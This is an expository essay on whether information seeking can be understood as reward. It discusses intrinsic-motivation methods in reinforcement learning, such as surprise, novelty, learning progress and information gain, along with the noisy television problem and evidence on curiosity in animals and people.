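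The theorem doesn't refute the claim that every agent maximises some reward. An agent that always goes left is following one of the four acceptable policies, and a reward of 1 for going left fits its behaviour perfectly. Abel and colleagues' result limits what a designer can specify with a reward, but it doesn't stop an observer from inventing a reward to fit the agent's behaviour afterwards.

Another of their results bears more directly on explanation. A task can be expressible by some reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. An observer who writes a new reward every time someone rearranges the rooms may therefore never find one that works for every arrangement, and has explained little about the agent.

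### A theory without reward that has a reward

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose that animals don't aim at reward. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to take as wide a variety of future paths through actions and states as it can, and it needs food only to keep moving. They write that "the problem of defining a reward function vanishes", but in the same introduction they call occupancy the agent's "intrinsic, immediate reward".

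The two statements are compatible because they use "reward" in different senses. When an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′, it receives

−α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

where π is the probability that the agent takes that action and p is the probability that the action leads to that state. The weights α and β set how much variety in actions and variety in outcomes count. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses evenly among nine moves receives ln 9, or 2.20 nats, at each step, and one that always makes the same move receives nothing.

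Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't need a designer to decide which places are rewarding. It has no "extrinsic" reward, a term they reserve for rewards that depend on neither the agent's policy nor the probabilities of what happens next. But the quantity it receives at each step is still summed over time with a discount factor, and its value function follows the usual recursive equation. Kiefer calls that quantity a reward function.

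In one simulation, the agent lived in four connected rooms with a food source in each and had to eat to keep moving. It visited all four rooms, whereas a comparison agent that maximised food spent most of its time at one source. When its energy ran low, the occupancy agent headed for food with almost no variation in its path. It received no direct reward for eating, but food had value because a starved agent has only one action left, staying put, and receives no further reward. An observer could easily conclude that food itself was the agent's reward.

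The occupancy agent isn't an information seeker. Its values don't depend on what it has already experienced, so teaching it about the rooms would not make them less attractive. When the researchers made one room move the agent about at random, agents with a positive β had nothing to learn there, yet they could favour or avoid the room depending on how far ahead they planned.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also rewrite a rival theory in terms of reward. They prove that in a deterministic world, with discounting and no final step, their version of an active inference agent is equivalent to one that earns 1 in every state where it is alive and 0 once it is dead. This rewriting is useful because a short rule captures everything the agent will do. By the same standard, occupancy is a reward too. The principle that animals maximise occupancy is a substantive claim, but whether to call occupancy a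 reward is a matter of terminology.

### One walk, many rewards

So far the agent's objective has been known, and the question was whether to call it reward. With an animal, an observer sees only the behaviour and must infer the objective from it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring a reward from what an agent does, and Abel and colleagues mention that it often narrows the reward down only to a class of equivalent ones.

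Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. Different nontrivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Walking straight to the room is the best policy in the corridor leading to Learnable under all three rewards below, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward | Value at Far | Value at Middle | Value at Near |
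|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for entering, 0 for any other move | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0 for moving forward or entering, a small cost for staying put or turning back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for entering, 0 for moving forward, a larger cost for staying put or turning back | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

Under the last reward, the agent loses 0.2 for each step it waits at Near. If it waited there forever, it would lose 2 after discounting, so it does better to enter and lose 1.

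A method called potential-based shaping turns the first reward into each of the others. The designer gives every cell a number Φ, which is zero inside the room, and adds γΦ(next cell) − Φ(present cell) to the reward for each move. These additions cancel along any route much as the information gains did, so the best policy stays the same. Lauri and colleagues use a similar transformation to make planning easier.

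As the agent approaches the room, value rises under the first reward, stays flat under the second, and falls under the third. An agent that only moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest value would fail under the last two, but a planner that also counts the reward for each move takes the same path under all three. In psychological terms, the first agent seems to want to be in the room, while the third is more like a patient who dreads the dentist but goes straight in because waiting is worse.

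Rearranging the corridor wouldn't tell these planners apart, because shaping preserves the best policy in any layout. The observer also has to assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018, the observer can't use behaviour to distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises the same reward with its sign reversed, or from one that follows a fixed rule and has no reward. They argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

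Approach alone therefore can't establish wanting, even when the animal takes a direct path and repeats it every day. A person's report that they went to the room hoping to learn something is a different kind of evidence, and so is an animal's working harder for one door than for another, but neither is conclusive on its own.

### What causes the behaviour

Rewriting information seeking as reward leaves open what inside the agent produces its choices. An agent that forecasts information, one that uses values learned from past bonuses and one with a frozen policy might all walk to Learnable. In a setting where all three do well, "it maximises expected information gain" describes each correctly.

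An engineer can tell them apart by changing one part and watching the path. The researchers did this when they removed the information term from the simulated rat that visited a cue. Similarly, a false belief that all the coins in Learnable are fair should change only the forecaster's path on its next trip.

Such tests can also provide evidence for or against reward if "reward" means a signal that the agent receives and learns from. Blocking that signal before the agent has explored a new set of rooms should then prevent it from learning to prefer the informative room. A forecaster with no such signal would still go to that room.

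## Where information-seeking agents spend their time

Either a forecaster or a reward learner can end up in the informative room, but only if the quantity it forecasts or learns from is larger there. Designers of curious agents have tried several such quantities, and some lead the agent away from anything it could learn.

### Four measures in three rooms

Suppose there are four agents, one seeking surprise, one novelty, one learning progress and one information gain. Novelty is how rarely an agent has encountered a state, regardless of what it expected to see, and learning progress is how fast its predictions are improving. The agents can move between the three rooms instantly, and they keep flipping coins forever.

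Like Orseau's entropy-seeking agent, the surprise seeker has no preference at first between Learnable and Noise but ends up in Noise.

The novelty seeker's choice of room depends on what its designer counts as a state. If each room is one state, the agent divides its time equally among the three. But suppose a state is the pattern of ten faces showing in a room, and the agent's bonus for seeing a pattern is 1/√N, where N is how often it has seen that pattern. Noise has 1,024 equally common patterns, so each stays rare for a long time. In Familiar, if the coins land heads nine times in ten, a single pattern (ten heads) turns up 35% of the time and soon stops being novel. If the agent always picks the room with the largest average bonus, it ends up spending roughly 70% of its time in Noise, 20% in Learnable and less than 10% in Familiar.

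At first, the information seeker flips only Learnable coins. After about 18 flips each, these coins are no more informative than the Familiar ones, so it then treats all twenty alike. About 59% of its first 1,000 flips are in Learnable. That share drifts towards 50%, while the gain from each flip shrinks towards zero. The seeker never enters Noise. An agent that seeks learning progress behaves in much the same way, provided it can measure its progress exactly.

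| What the agent seeks | Room it favours at first | Room it favours after long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Learnable and Noise equally | Noise |
| Novelty of rooms | none | none |
| Novelty of patterns | none | Noise |
| Learning progress | Learnable | Learnable and Familiar equally, with almost nothing left to gain |
| Information gain | Learnable | Learnable and Familiar equally, with almost nothing left to gain |

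None of these agents comes to prefer Familiar, the room whose structure the agent already knows. An ideal information seeker favours learnable structure only until it has learned it. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) shows the same loss of interest in an active inference simulation. A simulated rat explores an unfamiliar maze only to find out what is there, and each location stops attracting it after a visit. When the researchers removed the term for what the rat could learn, it stopped exploring.

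### The noisy television

Researchers call the surprise seeker's failure the noisy television problem, after an example that Yuri Burda and colleagues made well known in 2018. An agent that receives a bonus for prediction errors finds a television showing white noise. It can't learn to predict the next frame, because each frame is unrelated to the last. Bonuses elsewhere shrink as the agent learns, but the bonus for watching the television stays the same, so it eventually becomes the largest available.

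In *Curiosity-Critic*, a blog post on his own research, Bhaskara contrasts this agent with a cat that watches an erratic video for a while and then walks off.

In a second version of the problem, the agent holds a remote control, and one of its own actions produces the noise. It then doesn't need to approach anything, because it can surprise itself wherever it is.

Schmidhuber's switch from rewarding errors to rewarding improvement solves the problem in principle, but improvement is hard to measure. The method that needs the least computation is to update the model on one observation and check how far its error on that same observation falls. Suppose an agent flips a new coin and sees a head. Its forecast of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the surprisal of that head falls from 0.693 to 0.405 nats, and the agent rewards itself for an apparent improvement of 0.288 nats. But if the coin is fair,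 the agent has learned something false from noise, and its forecasts are worse because its average surprisal at the next flip has risen from 0.693 to 0.752 nats.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid checking progress on a single observation. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made in the same situation. The reward is

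expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

If the first network's expected squared error was 0.4 and is now 0.1, the reward is about ln 4, or 1.39. In front of the television, both errors are about the same, so the reward is close to zero.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of that gain. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations earns the larger reward.

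In the simplest test, a picture of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, an earlier method that estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the two cases different rewards. EDT, which rewards observations for being unlike earlier ones, kept giving the random digits a higher reward.

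A larger test used a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 positions an agent could visit. Without noise, EDT visited the most, averaging 1,276 over ten runs. Learning Progress Monitoring visited about 1,269, judging by its average over all conditions. It did best when one wall of the middle room showed random pixels (1,434 positions) and when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340).

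The results were similar in MountainCar, where an agent controls a car in a valley. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each method reached.

| Method | Without noise | With noise the agent can switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ICM-style prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |

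Noise reduced Learning Progress Monitoring's performance the least, but four other methods, including the two in the table, clearly outperformed it without noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points.

These tests count how many different places an agent reaches, not how long it spends in places it can learn about. Results from the game *Montezuma's Revenge* give better evidence about time spent. The agent's intrinsic reward fell as it learned the part of the game it had reached, then jumped when it entered a new part after about 20 million steps.

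### A grid that is half noise

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) directly measured where their agent spent its time. The agent walks on a 30-by-30 grid, and each cell shows it a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has a fixed picture, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of the same picture, so the agent can learn them. In the right half, the pixels are random on every visit. The agent starts at the boundary, just inside the noisy half, and takes 35,000 steps.

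Its reward is the current prediction error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training. A second network, the critic, makes this estimate from the cell and the action. It learns from the error left after each update to the main model. Prediction error in the noisy half can't fall below about 7.07 on the researchers' scale, and the critic's estimate was within 5% of this value after 400 steps. The critic learns quickly because it only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell will show.

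Bhaskara and Wang derive this reward from the total improvement in the agent's predictions over everything it has seen. When they add up those improvements over all of training, most terms cancel, as the information gains did earlier. Each visit then contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training.

| What the agent's reward measures | Final error on the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
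|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Novelty of its position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent that sought prediction errors learned nothing useful about the left half. Its error there was 7.07, the same as if it had predicted grey for every pixel.

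Two other results match the calculations for the rooms. An agent that measured the novelty of the picture instead of the novelty of its own position ended with an error of 6.84, because every picture in the noisy half is new. An agent rewarded for reducing its error on the observation it had just studied ended with an error of 2.94, which was worse than moving at random.

The agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, and the extra time there comes entirely from longer stays. It can't enter one half more often than the other because, as with the two rooms joined by a door, it has to enter them in turn. An agent with a value gradient could still be approaching the learnable half in the sense that, while in the noisy half, it steps left more often than right. Checking this requires the direction of its steps, since the share of time doesn't reveal it.

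The experiment also ended before the agent had learned the left half, where a perfect model would have zero error, so it covers only the first of the two phases in the rooms. With more training, the reward should have faded on both sides of the boundary, and the preference should have faded too.

### An agent that prefers order

In July 2026 an agent appeared whose reward could keep it in orderly places after it has nothing left to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, call it PRIME. Its objective for each action is

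expected information gain − λ × the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the rules

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, the average coin in each room scores as follows.

| Room | First flip | After the agent has learned the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.193 − 0.250 = −0.057 | −0.250 |
| Familiar | 0.023 − 0.151 = −0.128 | −0.151 |
| Noise | 0 − 0.347 = −0.347 | −0.347 |

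The agent begins in Learnable and later moves to Familiar, where the coins are more predictable. If it can choose individual coins, it will settle on the one that most consistently lands the same way, whichever room that coin is in. Information gain produces the early preference for Learnable, but the later preference for predictable coins comes entirely from a fixed penalty on noise that the designers added to the usual formula for expected free energy. This penalty works much like an ordinary reward for order.

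Furutanpey and Dustdar say the agent has no incentive to occupy places where little happens, since it prefers less variable outcomes only when its options are equally informative. But once it has learned everything, all its options are equally informative, so a planner with this objective would head for the predictable region.

Their experiments don't test this. They used two grids of 10 by 10 cells, one where the agent can catch randomly moving butterflies and one with a fixed maze. Each grid has about the same amount of noise throughout, so the agent can't choose between an orderly region and a noisy one. Their estimate of information gain, based on disagreement among networks, was also close to zero, so a simple count of past visits drove the exploration.

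PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for random walking. At its best, it reached the maze exit in 79% of episodes, but this had fallen to 4% by the end of training. Every other agent without a task reward also largely stopped going to the exit, while an agent rewarded for reaching it kept going there in 14 of 15 runs. Random network distillation, which has no penalty for noise, also did well in both environments, so the experiments give little reason to attribute PRIME's results to its noise penalty.

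### The alarm and the lively display

All of these agents might fail because they learn badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (October 2026) set that possibility aside in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by asking what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent must choose one of two permanent modes at the start. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. In play mode, the display stays active, with digits that respond to the agent's buttons and colours that change at random. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

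Viteri and colleagues compare inspecting with playing by asking whether the record from one could replace the record from the other. An agent that inspected can reconstruct what it would have seen in play mode by copying its record of the alarm and randomly generating the display's output from the known rule. An agent that played can't reconstruct the answer it skipped, because the alarm could still ring after any finite silence. Judged by the worst case, it can do no better than guess, and it will be wrong half the time. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative.

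Several well-known rewards choose play anyway:

- An agent that seeks surprise skips inspection however it discounts the future. Each colour on the active display is worth 0.693 nats of surprise, and the blank display is worth nothing.
- An agent with a bonus for rare observations skips inspection whenever it adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more, because the blank display keeps repeating one observation.
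- An agent that seeks empowerment, meaning influence over what it will observe later, skips inspection because its buttons control the digits.

An agent that maximizes information gain will inspect if it discounts the future or counts only the information it gains within some number of steps. Viteri and colleagues give the agent even odds that the alarm will ever ring, with each further delay half as probable as the one before. Inspecting yields 1 bit at once, and the agent expects 1 more bit from listening for the alarm. If it skips inspection, it expects the same 2 bits from listening alone, but later.

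If the agent adds up its gains forever without discounting, both choices total 2 bits and it has no reason to inspect. After ten silent alarm readings, an agent that skipped inspection believes at odds of 1,024 to 1 that the alarm will never ring, which is good enough for most purposes. Viteri and colleagues still count skipping inspection as a failure, because they require the record to work equally well in every possible world, however improbable the agent thinks that world is.

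The alarm example also shows that gathering information is different from spending time near its source. The inspecting agent takes one informative action and then sits in front of a blank display for the rest of its life. An observer who timed the two agents would probably conclude that the curious one was the agent watching the lively display.

### Many small changes of mind

Some rewards for changes in belief lead an agent to choose the less informative option. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent wants to know four independent facts, each as uncertain as a fair coin flip. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time.

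| Reward for each change in belief | All four at once | Three, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Squared change in the square roots of probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The last two rewards give a higher total for learning three facts one at a time than for learning four at once. There are sixteen possible combinations of facts. When the agent learns one fact, the probabilities of half the remaining combinations drop to zero and the rest double. The absolute changes add up to 1, so three such steps score 3. When the agent learns all four facts together, the probability of one combination rises from 1/16 to 1 and the others fall from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 1.88. Information gain avoids this problem because its expected total is the same however the evidence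 is divided.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this good behaviour is general when the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent gives each of them some probability, and it adds up its gains over unlimited time without discounting. A strictly more informative way of acting then always has a higher expected total. The same is true of the squared change in probabilities. The result also holds for some infinite sets of worlds, but not for the alarm's, as the tie at 2 bits shows.

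The guarantee doesn't cover agents that discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, 4 bits that arrive three steps later count as only 2.92, so 3 bits now are worth more. If taking the 3 bits rules out getting the 4, the agent will take the 3 and end up knowing less. And if the agent can learn either of two facts but never both, no reward can change that.

Viteri and colleagues ran a planning study on 22 small sets of worlds to see how such objectives behave over short periods. They compared six ways of choosing three actions: information gain, the squared change in probabilities, a bonus for rare observations, random choice, and two new objectives that directly measure how well a record could substitute for others. They then tested how well each record could substitute for the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. One of the new objectives beat the squared change in probabilities in 18 of the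 22 sets and lost in two.

This is a modest result. The researchers designed the comparison after looking at the same cases, and their new objectives had won none of the comparisons in an earlier benchmark. They also acknowledge that they used AI systems heavily throughout the research, including for the proofs, so independent checking would be valuable.

### People and random pictures

Hou and colleagues took the idea for their method from a study of people by Ten and colleagues (2021). According to Hou and colleagues, the study found that people monitor their learning progress as they explore and tend to choose what teaches them the most. If so, people, like Bhaskara's cat, should lose interest in noise.

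Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that people don't always lose interest. Their 57 participants moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three disks below each picture. A sequence of six pictures led towards a reward. At the fourth, one disk led into a region of 50 pictures with no rewards. There, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the sequence.

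Participants had to find a reward five times. They knew there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them almost impossible to reach. Each participant therefore kept finding the same one, and its value varied from person to person.

During the first search, the share of time people spent in the random region was about 14 percentage points higher in the second half than in the first. Those who had found the 2-franc reward kept exploring the region in later searches, with no sign of a decline. That could be sensible, since they knew better rewards existed. The 4-franc group is more revealing because they had already found the best reward. They explored less, but some still spent time among the random pictures.

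The participants weren't simply lost. Asked to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole route to the reward.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to the choices. In three, an agent learned separate values for money and for an intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain). The fourth had no intrinsic reward but began with optimistic expectations about money. The novelty model predicted people's choices best, followed by the information-gain model. By the fifth search, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

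Novelty lasts in this region because the 50 pictures arrive at random and each one stays fairly rare, as in the room with 1,024 patterns. An agent seeking information gain would lose interest once it had learned that the disks there lead to random pictures. The researchers group learning progress with information gain because both fade with experience. Their result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring learning progress keeps people from being drawn to noise, at least in a task like this one.

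The evidence has limits. The models have about 30 adjustable numbers, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of the data more than theories of how people think. The random region is also more like flicking through channels or scrolling through videos than watching white noise, because each item is a recognisable picture.

The layout also prolongs visits to the region. Even someone who clicked disks at random would see three pictures on average before leaving, so time spent there is a poor measure of how often people chose to enter. The model's success in predicting individual clicks is better evidence, because those clicks include the choice at the fourth picture.

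### Avoiding the unknown

People also sometimes avoid what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. Their goal was to learn which deck at each table had more cards of a given colour. On every turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. Exploration ended at an unpredictable moment, and they could earn money only after that, at 25 cents for each correct answer.

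People usually chose the table they were less sure about. But when their total uncertainty about the two tables exceeded about 1.28 nats, they strongly preferred the one they knew better. The maximum for two yes-or-no questions is 1.386 nats, so this happened only when people knew almost nothing about either table. About a fifth of all choices still fell in this range.

None of the four measures in the three rooms predicts this reversal. The researchers' explanation is that people save the mental effort of deciding what to explore by staying with what they have begun to understand. People who avoided uncertainty in this way did somewhat better on the final test, but they also approached it most strongly the rest of the time. Among people who approached it equally, those who avoided it more did worse.

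The size of people's uncertainty predicted their choices better than the amount they could expect to learn from the next card. These differ when a table's decks are almost identical, because a person stays unsure which deck has more orange cards even though each further card reveals very little. Someone guided by uncertainty would keep returning to that table, a mild form of the noisy television problem. In the experiment, people did return more often to tables that were harder to learn about.

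Because the test paid for correct answers, these choices don't show whether anyone would have turned over the cards for the sake of knowing.

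## Do animals and people want information?

The people at the card tables expected money for what they learned. To find out whether an animal or a person wants information for its own sake, an experimenter has to remove any such reward, and the evidence is stronger if the subject also has to give something up to get the information. Psychologists had results of this kind by the 1920s, well before they had a theory that could account for them.

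### Exploring on a full stomach

In the 1940s the leading American theory of motivation was Clark Hull's drive reduction, which explained approach by bodily need. A need such as hunger produces a drive, an internal tension that stirs the animal to act, and any act that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. A hungry rat therefore learns to approach the box where it has eaten. Under this theory, a rat with food, water and warmth should have no reason to go anywhere.

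Rats explore even when they don't need food or water. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes rats that explored a maze straight after a meal, and rats that crossed an electrified floor to reach new areas when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Other rats had gone 24 hours without food, but when they returned to their cage and found fresh bedding, they explored it before eating.

Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that opened only in the right order. The monkeys could see that it held no food, yet they worked at it until they could solve it accurately. Harlow thought their learning curves looked just like those of hungry or thirsty animals. Robert Butler shut monkeys in an opaque box with windows marked by colour. They learned which colour marked the window that would open for a short look at the room outside. K. C. Montgomery's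 rats learned to take the arm of a Y-shaped maze that led to a larger maze they could explore.

Butler's and Montgomery's animals learned a new response to reach something, so lingering can't explain what they did. Rats also tend to avoid the branch they took last time, and Montgomery helped show that they are avoiding the place rather than the turn. When the left and right branches quickly led to the same spot, the rats no longer had a strong preference.

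Some followers of Hull added an exploratory drive to the list of drives. But unfamiliar things seem to arouse this drive, so an animal that acted only to reduce it should avoid them.

Daniel Berlyne tried to solve this with a theory of arousal. Novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity raise an animal's arousal, and exploring their source lowers it again. Too little arousal is also unpleasant, so a bored animal seeks stimulation. The reward is a return to a comfortable middle level. The theory explains why animals both approach and avoid unfamiliar objects, but it fits either result equally well unless someone measures arousal separately.

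George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they wish to know. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) describes a trivia experiment by Loewenstein and others in which people were least curious when they thought they knew the answer, had little curiosity when they had no idea, and were most curious when they had a good guess but weren't sure. Dubey and Griffiths found the same peak.

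An information gap of the right size can explain why someone picks one question over another, but not why they want the answer at all, because Loewenstein's definition of the gap already includes a wish to know.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished wanting a reward from liking it, which Hull's theory had treated as one thing. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, stop seeking food and will starve beside it. Yet if an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, they make the same facial movements of pleasure as other rats. Berridge and Robinson concluded that these rats still like sugar but no longer want it. In their theory, wanting, which they call incentive salience, depends on dopamine in a way that liking doesn't.

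Curiosity may divide in a similar way. *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (Murayama, 2022) describes how Jordan Litman used the distinction to propose two kinds of curious personality. People with interest-type curiosity look forward to the pleasure of learning something new, while those with deprivation-type curiosity feel that something is missing and are driven to find it. Both would open the door to Learnable, but only the first would expect to enjoy it. Litman's evidence comes from questionnaires, so it can't establish that curiosity divides in the brain as appetite does in the rats.

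Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan came closer to separating the two in behaviour. In experiments published in 2016, people waiting in a room with trick pens clicked more of them when they didn't know which would give an electric shock than when the pens were labelled. The pleasure of the result doesn't easily explain the extra clicks. They may reflect wanting without liking, or relief from uncertainty may have outweighed the risk of a shock.

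Incentive salience best explains approach when there is a cue to approach. Anselme (2025), in *Unconscious will as a neurobehavioral mechanism against adversity*, objects that it doesn't explain why animals become more vigorous when cues are inconsistent or food is hidden. Rats sometimes approach a lever more when it delivers food half the time than when it always does. If a cue attracted them only because of the reward it predicts, they should approach the reliable lever more.

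Anselme treats uncertainty as a challenge that prompts extra effort, through a mechanism he calls unconscious will. He had already argued in *Exploratory search* (Anselme, 2023) that searching an unpredictable environment needs different psychological mechanisms from pursuing and eating what the animal finds. That would explain why an animal keeps going when nothing in view attracts it, as in the empty corridor.

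But vigour doesn't determine which way an animal goes. An animal that merely moved faster when uncertain would cover more ground and, by the 1/speed rule, spend less time wherever it felt uncertain. To explain approach to Learnable, extra effort has to combine with something that steers the animal, such as a memory of where the unanswered questions were. An experimenter could check this by measuring speed and heading separately as an animal becomes less sure where its food is.

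### Learning that leads to more questions

Murayama's framework is the best psychological defence of the view that information is a reward. In this framework, a person notices a gap in their knowledge and estimates how rewarding filling it would be. If the estimate is high enough, they look for the answer. Finding it is rewarding in itself, which raises the value they expect from looking for answers next time. The same cycle explains how people learn to work for food or money.

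What Murayama adds is an explanation of interests that last for years. The rooms of coins can't provide one, because they hold a fixed amount to learn and every flip leaves less. Hunger is similar in that a meal ends it. A trivia question also tends to end with its answer, and most experiments on curiosity use such questions or gambles. Real subjects are different, and Murayama gives three reasons why learning about them can increase the desire to learn more:

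- New knowledge exposes new gaps. Someone who has just learned multiple regression in statistics may now wonder how its coefficients differ from partial correlations, a question they couldn't have asked before.
- New knowledge can make the subject seem more valuable, as when a student realises that their dissertation depends on it.
- New knowledge makes the next piece easier to understand.

The first reason is plausible because learning can reduce uncertainty about old questions while adding new ones. Suppose that each pair of ideas a student knows raises the question of how the two are connected. Four ideas raise six such questions, and eight raise 28. If the student answers ten of them along the way, 18 remain open, three times as many as at the start.

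If an agent has a fixed set of hypotheses and earns a reward for each fall in entropy, its total reward can't exceed the uncertainty it started with. The learner in Murayama's framework keeps finding new things to be uncertain about, so its supply of reward can grow. This also gives the framework an advantage over theories in which an outside reward keeps a person at a task, since those need someone to keep supplying the reward.

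Murayama calls this a framework rather than a model and doesn't claim to have quantified it, but it suggests a test. If the reward from past answers drives the search, satisfying answers should lead people to ask more questions about a topic and disappointing ones should lead them to ask fewer, even when both were equally informative and left equally much to learn. An agent guided only by how much information it expects to gain would ask the same number after each.

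Some neuroscientists define reward in terms of approach. *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything, including a manipulation of the brain, that "instigates and reinforces approach behavior". On that definition, Butler's monkeys had a reward as soon as they learned to open the window. Butler's result can't test the framework's stronger claim that the value of an answer and the value of a meal go through one learning process.

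### An urge to investigate

Murayama's learner estimates how rewarding an answer would be. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks a curious animal needn't also have the idea of an answer, or of knowing something. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, he compares curiosity to hunger. The function of hunger is to obtain nutrients, but a hungry animal needn't have nutrients in mind, only an urge to eat the thing in front of it. A curious animal may likewise have an urge to sniff, look or move closer without representing knowledge as its goal.

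Carruthers rejects two other accounts of curiosity. Many philosophers have treated it as a desire to know, but that would require thinking about states of mind such as knowing, and it is controversial whether even monkeys can do that. Carruthers used to hold that curiosity is a desire-like attitude towards a question, such as "what is around here?" But a young rat's exploration of a new maze fades gradually as the maze becomes familiar, whereas finding any one thing nearby would already answer the question.

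His replacement starts with a signal of ignorance. For example, when a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader, groups of neurons representing "the leader will win" and "the other will win" build up activity and inhibit each other, so neither reaches the level that would count as a prediction. A separate group, which becomes active when recognition or prediction fails, reaches its threshold first. This triggers an urge to turn and watch before the chimpanzee decides anything.

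The brain then predicts what the movement will be like and gives the prediction a positive or negative value. Watching seems attractive, and the chimpanzee can weigh that against the danger of staying close. If it learns who wins, the signal of ignorance falls, the learning feels rewarding, and watching becomes more attractive next time. Children could learn to ask questions the same way, by discovering that certain sounds tend to produce answers.

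Carruthers explains curiosity without a desire for knowledge, but he keeps the reward. He says learning is rewarding and animals choose partly by anticipated reward. Only the first step in his account, from ignorance to an urge, involves no reward. If that step alone moved the animal, it would approach without any reward gradient, much as a person turns towards a loud noise. But then it could not stop itself when it was curious about a bear, and his theory is meant partly to explain that restraint.

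Carruthers suggests that people look at the aftermath of a car crash partly because resisting the early urge to look takes effort and is unpleasant, like not scratching an itch. They may also expect to learn a lot. A driver who looks only to avoid that effort and discomfort might give something up to look without valuing anything they would see.

Nagel defends the older idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. She argues that an animal can have this desire without having a concept of knowledge. It needs only an appetite for surprise, because animals learn by correcting their expectations and so gain knowledge in situations that violate them. Surprise acts as the reward for an appetite whose purpose is to gain knowledge.

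Nagel means something narrower by "surprise" than surprisal. White noise has a high surprisal at every moment, but she calls it unsurprising because nobody has any particular expectation about the next frame. On her theory, then, a curious animal wouldn't be drawn to the noisy television. But her theory also needs an account of when an animal has an expectation definite enough to violate, which surprisal doesn't require.

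Carruthers and Nagel disagree mostly about how to describe what the animal is seeking. Both could accept the evidence from the rats on the electrified floor, and both think reward plays a part in the rats' behavior.

### Two monkeys and an early answer

The best-known evidence that the brain treats information as a reward comes from Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*. They trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey received a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. Before the drink, a symbol appeared, whose shape showed which drink was coming if the monkey had chosen one target and was random if it had chosen the other.

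One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time, and the other nearly always. The information earned them no extra water, but it might have helped them prepare to drink it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which a later symbol always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived. The monkeys could now choose only when to find out, and they still preferred to know immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

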